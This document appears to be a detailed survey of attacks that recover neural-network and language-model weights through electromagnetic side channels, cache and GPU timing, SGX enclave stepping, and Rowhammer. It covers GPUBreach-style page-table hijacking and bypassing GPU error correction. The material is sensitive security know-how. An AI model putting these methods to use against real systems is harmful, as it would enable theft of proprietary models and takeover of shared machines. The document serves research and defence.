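*Kraken*, from March 2026, attacks the Tensor Cores, the units inside Nvidia GPUs that multiply small matrices in a single instruction and do most of a language model's calculations. *BarraCUDA* had attacked only the GPU's general-purpose units.

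The target was again a Jetson Orin Nano, this time running at 920 MHz, and the network had two layers with 32 kernels each. The paper doesn't state whether the weights came from training. Silicon is transparent to infrared light, so the researchers used an infrared photograph of the inside of the chip to find the GPU's processors (Nvidia calls them streaming multiprocessors). They then placed the probe directly above or next to one.

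A warp is the group of 32 calculations that a GPU runs together. In this network, one Tensor Core instruction combines each weight with 16 different inputs at the same time. The warp-level model in *Kraken* adds up the predicted signals of all 16 resulting sums, where *BarraCUDA* would have used only one:

P = HD(old sum 1, new sum 1) + … + HD(old sum 16, new sum 16)

HD is the Hamming distance. If the 16 sums vary equally and independently, adding them up makes the predictable part of the signal four times as large, because the variation in the total grows with the square root of the number of sums. The total signal stays the same, so the correlation rises fourfold and the attacker would need about a sixteenth as many traces.

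How much *Kraken* improves on *BarraCUDA* is unclear. *Kraken* gives both 300,000 and 100,000 as its average number of traces per weight, and contrasts this with "millions" for *BarraCUDA*. But *BarraCUDA* reports an average of 300,000 for 8-bit weights on the same type of device, with a maximum of 3 million. By the averages alone, *Kraken*'s attack needs between a third as many traces and the same number. It worked at a higher clock speed and on units that do more work in parallel, so the method may be better than this comparison suggests.

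The higher-order attack goes further by using several moments of the same trace. A kernel slides across the whole image, so the chip uses each of its weights again and again with different inputs. The researchers took the readings t₁ and t₂ from two moments when the chip used the same weight, and combined them into one:

t = (t₁ + t₂)²

The researchers then correlated this number with the sum of the two predicted signals. Attackers of encryption devices use similar combinations to defeat masking, a defence that splits each secret into random parts, but here the purpose is to reduce the number of traces needed. With three moments combined, the correct value of one weight ranked first after just over 10,000 traces.

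The researchers recovered all 288 weights of the first layer. They knew the architecture and set three of every four inputs to zero, so they had to guess only one 8-bit weight at a time. The paper doesn't report recovering the network's second layer.

### A language model from a metre away

The other half of *Kraken* studies a language model on a much larger GPU. The researchers ran Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, a trained model with public weights, on an Nvidia RTX 4090, a graphics card for gaming PCs. They recorded the unmodified card's radio emission with an antenna and a software-defined radio tuned to the card's standard boost clock frequency of 2,565 megahertz. The data being processed change the strength of the signal at this frequency, much as sound changes the strength of an AM radio signal. The radio therefore only has to sample a narrow band around that frequency, and the researchers didn't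 need an expensive oscilloscope that can follow the clock itself.

The researchers placed the antenna 25 cm from the chip, with the computer's glass panel removed, and then 100 cm away with the glass in between. By the usual formula, the far field of the 2.5 cm chip begins about 1 cm away. But they note that the chip may not be the part that radiates. If the radiating part were 30 cm long, the far field would begin about 1.5 m away, and both antenna positions would be too close to be in it.

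A statistical test showed that the emission depends on the value of a single weight. To find actual values, the researchers targeted one weight in each of three matrices in the model's first attention layer, where attention is the mechanism that lets a language model relate the tokens of a text to each other. They recorded the emission 500 times for each of 4,000 inputs, 2 million traces in all, and averaged the repetitions to reduce noise. From a metre away, the correct value ranked first out of 5,106 candidates for one matrix, fifth for another and twelfth for the third. At 25 cm without the glass, 1 million traces gave better results.

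So the attack identified one weight out of more than a billion and came close on two others. The GPU adds eight products before it writes a result, and the researchers made the task easier by assuming they already knew the other seven weights. Without that knowledge, an attacker would have to guess both the target weight and the combined contribution of the other seven, which gives up to 2⁴⁴ (about 18 trillion) combinations. The attacker would also have to keep that contribution constant from one trace to the next, which the paper says may not be practical with a language model because each token's list of numbers is fixed. The paper describes the far-field attack as a proof of concept that no one can exploit in practice yet.

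The antenna picked up cruder information much more easily. An observer can count the generated tokens because each one appears as a separate block in the recording. The count reveals something about how people use the model, but nothing about its weights.

*Kraken* presents the attack as a threat to developers who adapt a public model with LoRA, a technique that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. A thief can download the original weights and needs to recover only the additional ones. To steal a frontier model whose weights are all secret, a thief would have to recover all of them.

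### From a small device to a data-centre server

None of these weight-recovery experiments measured an accelerator built for data centres. The RTX 4090 comes closest, but it was a single card in an ordinary computer under the researchers' full control. *BarraCUDA* predicts that its method would extend to data-centre GPUs at a higher cost, but does not test this.

The most obvious difference is access. Someone who buys a Jetson can take off its heatsink and record for ten days. In a data centre, the attacker would need an employee, a technician or a tampered server to keep a probe in place for that long. They also couldn't remove the cooling. *Kraken* warns that even a 4090 might overheat and shut down without its heatsink, which could expose the attack, and data-centre chips often use more power. But the signal near the Jetsons' capacitors suggests that an attacker may not have to reach the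 chip. They could also practise on their own server.

A data-centre GPU also spreads the work over far more streaming multiprocessors. The Jetson Nano has one and the Orin Nano has eight, while Nvidia's H200 has 132. *BarraCUDA* proposes finding each one with a probe, and using several probes at once if a large network keeps them all busy. If each of the 24 chips that serve the trillion-weight model had 132 multiprocessors, the attacker would have to cover about 3,200 of them and work out which part of each matrix each chip handles.

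Servers process many users' requests together in a batch. This hinders an attacker only slightly if they know every input in the batch. On the Orin Nano, going from 1 image to 16 raised the traces needed per weight from about 300,000 to 500,000. With a warp-level model, known extra inputs can also help, because they give more measurements of the same weight. The *Kraken* leakage tests used batches of 32 and 128, each of which repeated a single input. On a public service, the other requests come from strangers, so the attacker can't predict the signals they cause, and those signals only add noise. Someone inside the data centre who can reserve a machine for their own requests avoids this problem.

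Rounding weights to 8 or 4 bits may make an attack easier. Horváth and colleagues expect attacks to be substantially more efficient against the 8-bit floating-point format because each weight has fewer possible values. Software also often scales each block of weights so that the largest one falls at the end of the available range, so an attacker can infer that at least one weight in every block has that value. But a GPU can also combine more weights at once when each takes fewer bits. The instructions that *Kraken* examines can add eight products of 16-bit weights or sixteen products of 8-bit weights. The weights in a sum total 128 bits in both cases, so an attacker who had to guess them all together would gain nothing from the smaller format.

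Metal shielding would stop the far-field leak, according to *Kraken*, though it protects less against an attacker who can put a probe inside the case. Server cases are already metal, but they have openings for air and cables, and the 4090 experiment tested only glass. An antenna in a data centre aisle would also pick up many identical chips running at similar frequencies, and the attacker would have to separate the target's signal from the rest.

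## Why has no one recovered a large model through a physical side channel?

The attacks on real chips recover weights one at a time, and a large model has far too many weights for that. But size may not be the main obstacle. Qaiss and colleagues simulated an attacker who faces none of the difficulties of measuring a real chip, and even this attacker failed to recover a network with 21 layers.

### An attacker with perfect recordings

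The simulation used trained image classifiers. For every weight and every input image, the researchers calculated the exact Hamming weight or Hamming distance of the running sum and gave the attacker these numbers instead of traces. The numbers contained no noise, needed no alignment, and showed each sum separately, whereas a GPU computes many sums at once. The attacker also knew the architecture and didn't have to recover the parameters of batch normalisation, a step that rescales the data between layers.

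The rest was ordinary correlation power analysis (CPA), with the same range of 16-bit candidates as in *BarraCUDA*. The attacker had to calculate each layer's inputs from the weights recovered so far, so mistakes in one layer could cause errors in later ones.

The main target was an eight-layer network with about 550,000 weights that classifies small photographs from the public CIFAR-10 dataset into ten categories with 84.45 percent accuracy. In simulation, 150,000 traces were not enough to recover every weight correctly. Fewer than ten traces reveal a complete key for AES, a standard cipher, in the same kind of simulation.

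### Deeper layers see less variety

CPA needs varied inputs. If a weight always meets the same input, every candidate value predicts a constant signal, and collecting more traces doesn't help. The attacker can choose varied inputs for the first layer, which is why Fillo and colleagues targeted the very first weight of their network. In deeper layers, the inputs are whatever the earlier layers produce.

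A cipher scrambles its data until they look random, whereas a classifier discards details that don't affect the class, so photographs of many different cats end up as similar numbers. ReLU reduces the variety further by producing many zeros.

Earlier attacks often used images of random pixels. In the simulation, those images led to more incorrectly recovered weights than real photographs did in nearly every layer, and the gap widened with depth. The advantage of photographs helps the attacker, since they are easy to find.

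Random weights are also a poor substitute for trained ones. Qaiss and colleagues tried the attack on two untrained versions of the eight-layer network, using random inputs. In one, the weights were so large that the results soon exceeded the largest number the 16-bit format can hold. In the other, the results shrank towards zero. The attack recovered no weights correctly from the fourth or fifth layer onwards in either version, but it got much further into the trained network.

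An attacker can recover some of the lost variety in image networks because each kernel slides across the whole picture. A weight that is multiplied almost entirely by zeros at one position may be multiplied by many different numbers at another. Qaiss and colleagues chose the position with the most distinct inputs for each weight. This produced a copy of VGG-11, a widely used 11-layer network, that was as accurate as the original, whereas 40,000 traces were not enough to copy it using a single fixed position.

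### When two weights give the same sum

Rounding causes a different problem. The 16-bit format in the simulation stores only ten binary digits after the leading one, so the gap between neighbouring numbers grows as the numbers get larger. The gap is about 0.00098 between 1 and 2, and about 0.0078 between 8 and 16.

Suppose the true weight is 1, the input is 1, and the attacker wants to rule out the next possible weight, 1.00098. If the running sum so far is 0.5, the new sum would be 1.5 or 1.50098. The format can store both, so the chip would handle different bits in the two cases. If the running sum is 8, the exact results are 9 and 9.00098, which both round to 9 in this format. The bits and the signal are then identical in both cases, so better measurements would not help the attacker.

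A very small weight can have no effect on the running sum. If the sum is 8 and the input is 1, weights of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003 all leave the sum at 8, because each product is less than half the gap between 8 and the next number the format can represent.

Multiplication also needs rounding, since an exact product has more digits than the format can hold. On average, the correct weight and the closest wrong candidate gave the same product for about a quarter of the inputs. For the second weight in a sum, the two gave the same running sum for about half of the inputs. Towards the end of a long sum, that share approached 100 percent, because the running sum tends to grow as the chip adds more products. Ciphers largely avoid this problem, since changing one bit of the key usually changes many bits of the result.

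With perfect recordings, a wrong candidate can tie with the right one only if it predicts the same signal on every trace, so more traces make exact recovery more likely. The attacker soon recovered the first and last layers of the eight-layer network exactly, but several layers in between still had errors after 150,000 traces.

The attack also sometimes recovered a unit's weights with all their signs reversed. If all the inputs to a unit are zero or positive, reversing the signs of its weights reverses the sign of every sum, which changes one bit in each nonzero sum, always in the same direction. Correlation ignores a constant difference, so the two versions look almost the same. In the last layer, where each class has its own set of weights, a reversed set makes the copy consistently fail on one class. This reduced the accuracy of the copies made from 6,000 and 7,000 traces. The attacker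 can find the faulty class with a few labelled photographs and reverse the signs again.

### Exact weights and working copies

A thief doesn't usually need every bit of every weight, so Qaiss and colleagues also tested whether the copies classified images as accurately as the originals. The table gives the results with perfect recordings of the Hamming distance.

| Target | Layers | Weights | Traces | Result |
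|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES | – | 16 key bytes | fewer than 10 | exact key |
| Small image network | 8 | 550,000 | 5,000 | copy as accurate as the original |
| Small image network | 8 | 550,000 | 150,000 | some weights still not exact |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 9.7 million | 20,000 | copy as accurate as the original |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 11 million | 200,000 | attack fails in the penultimate layer |

An attacker who sees Hamming weights instead needs 20,000 traces to make a working copy of the small network. Different sums had the same Hamming weight, or number of ones, more often than they gave the same Hamming distance.

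The failed attack on ResNet-18 took about 2,400 GPU-hours, which costs more than $5,000 at the rental price the researchers quote. The attack might have worked with more traces, but it would also have cost more.

Qaiss and colleagues conclude that depth matters much more than the number of weights. VGG-11 has about 18 times as many weights as the small network but only three more layers. It needed four times as many traces. ResNet-18 is only slightly larger than VGG-11 but has nearly twice as many layers, and ten times as many traces were not enough.

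The paper's claim that the number of traces grows exponentially with depth is less certain. It is supported by a comparison of only three networks, and the required number is unknown for one of them. Within VGG-11, the attacker needed 500 traces to recover the second layer approximately, 1,000 for the third, 2,000 for the fourth and 5,000 for the fifth. If the number had kept doubling, the eleventh layer would have needed 320,000, yet 20,000 were enough for a fully accurate copy. This may be partly because a copy can work with many wrong weights near the end. In one of VGG-11's last layers, for example, some inputs were always zero, so the attacker couldn't recover the weights multiplied by them, but those weights didn't affect the network's answer either.

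### Adding noise

The researchers then added random noise to the perfect recordings of the small network. The noise, like the signal, is a number of bits. For comparison, the Hamming weight of a random 16-bit number typically varies by about 2 around its average of 8.

With noise of 4, a working copy took about 200,000 traces instead of 5,000. With noise of 8, it took about 400,000, and with noise of 16, even 800,000 were not enough. These figures are for a fixed kernel position, and choosing better positions improved the results.

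Real measurements are much noisier than that. Qaiss and colleagues could not read the noise level directly from the *BarraCUDA* data, so they estimated it by simulating the experiment. They used EfficientNet with random weights, random inputs and 12.24 million traces, and gave the attacker the correct earlier values at every step. They adjusted the noise until the success rate matched the physical attack's. At a noise level of 850, the simulated attack exactly recovered 85.76 percent of the 864 weights in the first layer and 76.39 percent of the 288 weights in the second.

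The researchers kept this noise level and number of traces but switched to a trained EfficientNet and realistic images, and stopped correcting the attacker's mistakes. Exact recovery fell to 33.9 percent in the first layer and 1.74 percent in the second. On the small network, the first layer reached 38.3 percent. Because they changed the weights, the images and the treatment of errors together, the experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed to the drop. But mistakes in earlier layers can't explain the poor result in the first layer, since no layer comes before it.

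A rough calculation suggests that the attack went wrong there because close neighbours of the correct weight are much harder to rule out than unrelated candidates. If the signal varies by 2 and the noise by 850, the correct weight should have a correlation of about 0.0024. With 12.24 million traces, an unrelated candidate gets about 0.0003 by chance, so the attacker can easily rule it out. A close neighbour predicts almost the same signals as the correct weight, so their correlations differ by far less than this chance variation.

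The estimate of 850 comes from matching one success rate on one small computer, so it isn't a general measure of GPU noise. A better probe would lower it, as would a better leakage model, such as the one Horvath and colleagues developed for *Kraken*. Qaiss and colleagues nevertheless doubt that a better signal and more traces will be enough to recover full models, and think it will take new methods.

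On highly parallel chips, the noise around one weight's signal includes the signals of all the other weights being processed at the same time. *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* simulates units that multiply the same input by different weights simultaneously, with no other source of noise. If the units varied equally and independently, the ratio of one unit's signal variance to that of the others combined would be 1/(N − 1) for N units. In the simulation, the ratio approaches zero beyond 16 units. CPA can still work with a weak signal, but according to the paper, an attacker will probably eventually need a probe close enough to isolate a small part of the chip.

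### Errors that die out

An approximate copy works because many errors disappear on the way through the network. If the correct sum is −2 and the copy's sum is −1.9, ReLU turns both into zero. The rounding that hides the exact weight also often removes the effect of a small error in it. When Qaiss and colleagues changed one weight in a kernel by the smallest possible amount, the running sums matched the original ones within a few additions more than 80 percent of the time.

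The share of wrong numbers rises in convolutional layers, because they combine many inputs and one wrong number can affect many results. It falls again after ReLU and batch normalisation.

Approximate copies were also useful for attacking the original. The researchers made adversarial examples, images altered slightly so that a model misclassifies them. Examples made using a copy recovered from 5,000 traces fooled the original about as often as examples made using the original itself.

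An extraction that fails partway can still save the attacker some work. The attacker can tell where it fails because the best candidate no longer stands out from the others, and can then keep the layers before that point and train the rest from scratch. The more layers Qaiss and colleagues kept, the fewer labelled images they needed to come within 1.1 percentage points of the original network's accuracy. However, they used CIFAR-10, the same dataset the original networks were trained on. Someone who stole part of a frontier model would have to find suitable data elsewhere and pay to train most of a very large network.

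Adnan Siraj Rakin, a computer scientist at Binghamton University, also recommends combining leaks with training. In a post on Computer Architecture Today, a blog for computing researchers, he argues that recovering the exact weights of a large language model may be impossible, and that attackers should aim for a model that gives the same answers on the inputs they care about. He thinks attackers may often need to learn only the signs of the weights, how many are zero, or how the developer rounded them, and can leave the rest to training. He doesn't test this on a large model in the post, and he concedes that the training usually assumes access to part of the original data, which an attacker may not have.

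### Combining a physical signal with queries

An attacker can use the physical signal to help with cryptanalytic extraction instead of measuring each weight. This kind of extraction requires finding the inputs at which ReLU units switch on or off, which is hard if the model returns only a label. Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues (2024), in *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks*, detect the switch from the chip's electromagnetic emission.

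The software on the microcontroller computes ReLU in constant time, which is meant to prevent timing attacks. It copies the sign bit of a 32-bit number across all 32 positions, inverts the result, and uses that as a mask to either keep the number or set it to zero. The mask is 32 ones if the unit is on and 32 zeros if it is off. This is the largest possible difference in Hamming weight between two 32-bit values, so the two states should be comparatively easy to distinguish. The attacker sorts the traces into two groups by similarity and doesn't need a second device to practice on.

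The attacker finds the switching point by starting with one input that turns the unit on and another that turns it off, then repeatedly testing the midpoint. For example, a unit that switches on at x = 2 is off at 0 and on at 5. It is on at the midpoint, 2.5, so the switching point lies between 0 and 2.5. It is off at the next midpoint, 1.25, so the switching point lies between 1.25 and 2.5. The attacker calculates the weights layer by layer from many such points, as in other cryptanalytic attacks. Unlike the model's answer alone, the trace also shows which unit switched.

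Coqueret and colleagues report copying a network with 1.7 million parameters that agreed with the original on 93.2 percent of test images. A shortened version of MobileNet, with 5,234 parameters in a more complex architecture, reached 88.4 percent. But these results assume the attacker always reads a unit's on/off state correctly from one trace. In measurements of 12 units on the real chip, a single trace gave the correct state 85.9 percent of the time. Finding one switching point takes about 40 readings, so an attacker relying on single traces would locate only 0.2 percent of the points correctly (0.859⁴⁰).

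The attacker can repeat each reading and take the majority answer. The researchers calculate that 13 traces per reading would raise the accuracy to 99.9 percent, which would make 96.1 percent of the points correct. The attack on the larger network took about 67 million queries with perfect readings, so a real attack would need roughly 870 million traces and would still have to deal with some wrong points. The researchers suggest ways to handle those points but have not tested them.

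Unlike in the CPA simulation, errors grew from layer to layer. In the shortened MobileNet with 32-bit numbers, the largest error in a weight rose from about 0.000002 in the first layer to 0.05 in the last hidden one. This is probably because the method calculates each weight from a measured position, which is never exact, while CPA picks from a list that includes the exact value. The last layer caused most of the disagreement with the original model, because it has no ReLU and the attacker had to train it on that model's labels.

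### From image classifiers to language models

Qaiss and colleagues did not test their methods on any language models. They point out that GPT-3 has 96 Transformer layers and PaLM has 118, and they consider their methods unlikely to scale to such models. Each of those layers also contains several weight matrices in sequence, so an attacker would have to complete more steps than there are layers.

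Any figure for a language model is an uncertain extrapolation. Going from 8 to 11 layers quadrupled the number of traces needed to make a working copy. If the number quadrupled again with every three further layers, a 96-layer model would need about 2 × 10²¹ traces. Collecting them at one per millisecond would take some 70 billion years. But this estimate is based on two image networks, and there are reasons to think language models would behave differently.

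A language model may lose less variety with depth than an image classifier does. A classifier with ten classes can discard nearly everything about a photograph, while a language model has to choose among tens of thousands of tokens at every position. No one has measured whether this makes the deeper layers of a language model easier to recover.

Rounding may also matter less than in the simulation, which kept its running sums in 16 bits. *Kraken* found that an RTX 4090 running a small Llama model multiplies 16-bit numbers but adds the products in 32 bits. By a rough calculation, two neighbouring weights in that model would give the same sum only if the running sum were tens of thousands of times larger than the product. Qaiss and colleagues themselves think models with whole-number weights might be easier to attack.

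Many attacks on image networks set unwanted inputs to zero, but an attacker can't do this with a language model. In *Kraken*, Horvath and colleagues conclude that an attacker would have to target the individual multiplications inside the Tensor Cores, which they didn't attempt. The hybrid method would face the same obstacles as other cryptanalytic attacks on language models, because it can't test a midpoint between two tokens.

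Computing the weights would be expensive even with perfect recordings. The ResNet-18 attack cost about a twentieth of a cent per weight. At that rate, recovering a model with one trillion weights would cost around $470 million, which may be as much as a frontier training run costs. This assumes the same number of traces and candidates per weight, but an 8-bit weight has only 256 candidates instead of about 35,000, so the cost could fall to a few million dollars. The attacker would still need usable recordings of every weight, which no one has obtained even from a small language model.

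Researchers have had more reason to pursue secrets other than weights. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) uses electromagnetic emission to recover the input and output text of language models on small devices. That text is short, and if the model is public, the attacker can recover it without knowing any secret weights.

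## What can other software on the same machine learn about the weights?

An attacker who can't get a probe near the chip may still be able to run a program on the same computer. Cloud companies rent out parts of servers, so programs from different customers often run on the same machine. The operating system stops them from reading each other's memory, but they share caches, memory chips and sometimes a GPU. One program can time its own work and infer from the delays what another is doing. Researchers have recovered the architecture of several models this way, but the delays rarely reveal the value of a weight. To get exact weights in bulk, an attacker has to break the separation between programs and copy the memory directly.

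### What the cache gives away

A cache is a small, fast memory inside the processor that holds recently used data. If a program needs data that isn't there, it has to wait for the much slower main memory, and it can measure this delay.

Attackers mainly use two methods. Flush+Reload requires the attacker and the victim to use the same library, which the operating system keeps in memory only once to save space. The attacker removes a piece of the library's code from the cache, waits briefly, and reads it again. A fast read means the victim used that code in the meantime. Prime+Probe works without shared memory. The attacker fills part of the cache with their own data and later checks whether any of it has become slow to read, which means the victim's data has pushed it out.

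Both methods reveal which code or data the victim used, but not what the data contains. This is often enough to steal an encryption key, because some cipher programs run different code or read different table entries depending on the key. But a program that multiplies matrices usually reads all the weights in the same order, whatever their values. *DeepSteal* (Rakin, Chowdhuryy and colleagues, 2021) gives this as a reason why earlier attacks of this kind had not recovered detailed weights.

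Software cuts large matrices into blocks that fit in the cache, so a matrix's size affects cache activity. The block size is public or easy to work out, so an attacker who counts the blocks can estimate the matrix's dimensions. *Cache Telepathy* (Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas, 2018) did this by watching for two functions that a common matrix library uses to copy the blocks. It recovered each matrix's dimensions either almost exactly or as a range.

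These dimensions reveal the design of the network. In an image network, the software usually turns each convolutional layer into a matrix multiplication, and the attacker can calculate the width of the layer's kernels:

kernel width = √(rows of the layer's input matrix / rows of the previous layer's output matrix)

If the two matrices have 576 and 64 rows, the kernels are 3 pixels wide. An unusually long pause between two multiplications shows where the network adds the output of an earlier layer.

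For VGG-16, a public image network, the attack reduced more than 10³⁵ possible architectures to 16 with one matrix library and 64 with another. For the more complicated ResNet-50, it reduced more than 5.8 × 10⁴⁶ to 512 with the first library and 6,144 with the second. An attacker could then train the remaining candidates and keep the one that performs best. The initial totals include only common designs, so an unusual network might not be among the candidates.

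The attacker's program had to run on the same processor chip as the model. In 2018, companies such as Facebook and Amazon ran much of their inference on ordinary processors, but frontier language models run on GPUs. The architecture is also less secret than it used to be. Rakin points out in Computer Architecture Today that most practical applications use some version of an existing model, so an attacker often only has to recognise which one.

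### Sharing a GPU and reading its counters

Two programs can share a GPU by taking turns or by running at the same time. The attacker's program repeatedly runs a small task and times it. The task slows down when the victim's program is using the same memory or arithmetic units, so the timings show when the victim is busy and what kind of work it is doing. Layers of different sizes and types produce different timing patterns.

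These patterns, too, mostly reveal the architecture. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes the attacks in two earlier papers, *Leaky DNN* and *Spy in the GPU-box*, as leaking model "parameters". But that word can also mean settings such as the size of a layer, and Rakin lists the switching between programs on a GPU among the channels that have revealed architectures.

Chips also have performance counters, which count events such as memory reads and cache misses so that programmers can find out why their code is slow. Someone who can read the counters while a model runs can see how much work each layer does, without inferring it from delays. *A Systems Perspective on Compound AI Threats and Countermeasures* (Sarbartha Banerjee, Prateek Sahu and colleagues, 2024) associates this kind of access with public clouds, where attackers can run their programs on the same machine as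 a model. An operator can prevent this access by letting only administrators read the counters.

A counter adds up events from thousands or millions of calculations, so it can't single out one weight, but it may reveal something about the weights as a whole. For example, if the software skips zero weights to save time, a layer with many zeros causes fewer memory reads. Rakin expects such information to become easier to obtain as developers use more of these shortcuts.

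### Weights from an activation function

Some programs run different code depending on the numbers they process. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (Spielman, Oswald and colleagues, 2025) used these differences to recover weights from an Intel SGX enclave, a protected area of memory that even the machine's administrator can't read.

The administrator still controls the operating system, and SGX doesn't hide which areas of memory the protected program uses. A tool called SGX-Step interrupts the program after every instruction and records which 4-kilobyte page of memory the program just used. The researchers could count how many instructions each function took from this record.

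One attack targeted the exponential function, which many networks use to calculate a unit's output. If the function's input is above about 88.72, the result is too large for a 32-bit number, and the function stops after 17 instructions. If the input is below about −103.97, the result is too small, and the function stops after 18. Inputs between these limits usually take more instructions. By changing the network's input and counting the instructions, an attacker can find the point at which a unit crosses a limit.

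Suppose a unit calculates w · x + b and passes the result to the exponential function. The attacker finds that it crosses the upper limit at x = 43.86 and the lower one at x = −52.485:

43.86w + b = 88.72

−52.485w + b = −103.97

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 96.345w = 192.69, so the weight is 2 and the bias is 1. A unit with more inputs needs more equations.

The main target was a small network that predicts medical insurance costs from 11 inputs. Its first layer has 100 units, each with 11 weights and a bias, for a total of 1,200 parameters. The attacker needs 12 crossing points for each unit and finds each one by repeatedly halving the range that contains it. At 20 steps per point, this takes 24,000 runs of the network, plus some to find suitable starting values.

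After 20 steps, the average error was 0.008, but the largest was 4.5. After 55 steps, the average fell to 0.0004 and the largest to 0.15. Spielman and colleagues compare this with an older method that needed about 100 queries per parameter. However, the older method used only the model's answers, while their method requires complete control of the operating system.

Deeper layers were harder to attack. In a second network, the first layer used the sigmoid function, whose output always lies between 0 and 1, so the attacker couldn't send the second layer numbers large enough to bring its units near the outer limits. The exponential function has other limits closer to zero, but they come in positive and negative pairs that the attacker couldn't tell apart. For one unit with five unknown parameters, the researchers found 35 crossing points but couldn't solve the equations without knowing the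 signs.

Whether a function has this weakness depends on how programmers write it. In a survey of popular machine learning libraries, the researchers found it in PyTorch's sigmoid but not in its ReLU. Fast libraries often apply the same instructions to several numbers at once, which discourages code that treats some numbers differently. Developers could deliberately avoid the leak, as they already do in encryption software.

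Spielman and colleagues also mention a leak through the timing of arithmetic. Some processors take longer to calculate with extremely small numbers, and earlier researchers showed that precise timings could in certain cases reveal a full model. They didn't specify whether this works against real machine learning libraries.

Neither approach would transfer easily to a large language model. The SGX attack depends on feeding in numbers of any size, and according to the paper, rescaling or rounding the inputs might block the fast search. A language model accepts only tokens and repeatedly rescales its data between layers.

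### Reading bits with Rowhammer

Main memory stores bits as small electric charges arranged in rows. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses one row so rapidly that charge leaks from a neighbouring row and some of its bits flip. Attackers normally use this to change data they can't write to, but DeepSteal uses it to read data.

Whether a weak cell flips depends on the bits directly above and below it. A cell that holds 0 flips to 1 most reliably if both neighbours hold 1. The attacker arranges for the victim's weights to sit in the row above the weak cell, and controls the other two rows. They write 0 into the weak cell and 1 below it, then hammer the rows on either side. The victim's bit is 1 if the cell flips and 0 if it doesn't. The victim's data doesn't change, so the model continues to work normally.

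To get the weights next to weak memory cells, the attacker first fills the memory, which forces the operating system to move the victim's data to disk. They then free selected pages beside those cells. The system reuses the most recently freed pages first, so the attacker can predict where each piece of the model will be stored when the victim loads it again. They use a cache attack to detect when the model starts on each layer. Each round reveals only some of the bits, so the attacker repeats the process.

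The researchers tested this on ResNet-18 with 8-bit weights, using a desktop processor with 8 gigabytes of older DDR3 memory, in which 0.017 percent of the cells were vulnerable. After about 4,000 rounds, they had recovered more than 90 percent of the top bits, which show whether a weight is negative, and all eight bits of 55 to 63 percent of the weights.

The attacker then trains a substitute with the same architecture and uses the known bits to limit each weight. An 8-bit weight can be any whole number from −128 to 127. If the top bit is 0, it must lie between 0 and 127, and if the next bit is 1, between 64 and 127. The training software keeps the weight in this range and also pulls it towards the middle:

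total loss = usual loss + λ · Σ |w − middle of the range|

The constant λ sets the strength of the pull. The software leaves fully known weights unchanged and trains completely unknown ones normally. The attacker also had 4,096 labelled images, about 8 percent of the original training data.

The table shows the results for ResNet-18 when the attacker used only the top bits. For the last column, the researchers used each substitute model to alter images so that the original model would misclassify them. A lower number in that column means a more successful attack.

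| Information the attacker had | Days of hammering | Accuracy of the substitute | Accuracy of the original on altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture only | – | 72.7% | 62.6% |
| Top bits from 1,500 rounds | 3.9 | 77.0% | 54.8% |
| Top bits from 3,000 rounds | 7.8 | 85.4% | 12.5% |
| Top bits from 4,000 rounds | 10.4 | 88.7% | 2.2% |
| All original weights | – | 93.2% | 0% |

Using all the recovered bits took 17.3 days and raised the substitute's accuracy by only half a percentage point. The additional bits helped more with a different network, VGG-11.

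Rakin and colleagues report that MixMatch, an existing method for training with little data, was about two percentage points more accurate than DeepSteal, even though it used no stolen bits. They suggest combining the two. The stolen bits made a clearer difference to the altered images, which fooled the original model almost as well as if the attacker had known all its weights.

At the same speed, collecting the top bits of a trillion weights would take one machine about 2,600 years.

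### Rowhammer on a GPU

*GPUHammer* (2025) showed that Rowhammer also works on the memory of an Nvidia RTX A6000, a GPU for workstations and cloud servers. The attack flipped bits in another program's model weights, which made the model much less accurate but didn't reveal anything about the weights.

*GPUBreach* uses the same fault to read the weights. The GPU uses page tables to translate a program's addresses into physical memory locations, which also prevents programs from accessing each other's memory. The attacker flips a bit in one of their own page-table entries so that it points to another page table, which they can then edit. By changing that table to point to any location they choose, they can read or change everything in the GPU's memory.

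This works only if a page table lies next to the attacker's data, in a row with a weak cell. The researchers found that the GPU's driver creates new tables in ordinary memory once the first area for them is full. They kept the memory almost full, so that each new table forced some data out to the host computer and caused a measurable delay. They used this delay as a timing side channel to learn when to free the page they wanted the driver to use.

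Once they had access, the researchers copied about 16 gigabytes of weights from a running language model in a minute and a half. At that speed, reading one of the 24 chips that hold the trillion-weight model would take about eight minutes. The attacker reads the stored numbers directly, so the attack needs no correlation or training. The researchers tested models with 7 or 8 billion weights and used the copies only to identify which family a model belonged to. They didn't run the copies.

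The attack can also take over the host computer. The driver trusts certain messages that the GPU writes into shared memory, and the researchers gained full administrator rights by manipulating one. This worked even with the standard protection that limits which parts of the host's memory a GPU can access.

*GPUBreach* switched off error correction, a feature that slows the GPU somewhat and uses some of its memory. The paper found two cloud providers that also left it off by default on such GPUs. Nvidia recommends turning it on, and it stopped the early attacks because it repairs any single wrong bit in a block of 16 bytes. It can detect two wrong bits but can't repair them, and three can go undetected.

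Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, found a way to cause enough bit flips to defeat it. GPU memory has a mechanism meant to protect rows next to those that a program accesses unusually often. Attackers access decoy rows to divert this protection, but that leaves less time for the rows that cause the flips. *GPUThor* worked out when the protection acts and, between those times, concentrated on the rows that cause flips. On the A6000, this produced about 114,000 flips per gigabyte, compared with 16 in *GPUHammer*.

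With error correction on, the attackers caused an uncorrectable error about once an hour, and each such error disables the GPU until someone resets it. They also gained elevated privileges. Three bit flips in one block can corrupt an entry without being detected. Even after the GPU detects a double error, the attacker's program can keep using the corrupted data for about 10 milliseconds.

All these GPUs use GDDR6 memory, whereas the large data-centre chips that serve frontier models use HBM, which consists of stacked memory chips. According to *GPUBreach*, nobody has demonstrated Rowhammer on server GPUs with HBM. They may still be vulnerable, though. *GPUHammer* cites tests on separate hardware in which an older version, HBM2, began to flip bits after about 20,000 accesses, and an Nvidia security notice lists several GPU generations that may be affected, including recent ones.

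### Attacks that expose conversations

Sometimes a program can read another's data without causing a fault or measuring a signal. *LeftoverLocals* (2024) describes GPUs that failed to clear their local memory, a small, fast area for temporary results, before the next program started. The researchers wrote a program that repeatedly read and saved the leftover data, and used it to reconstruct the answers of a language model that another user was running on the same GPU.

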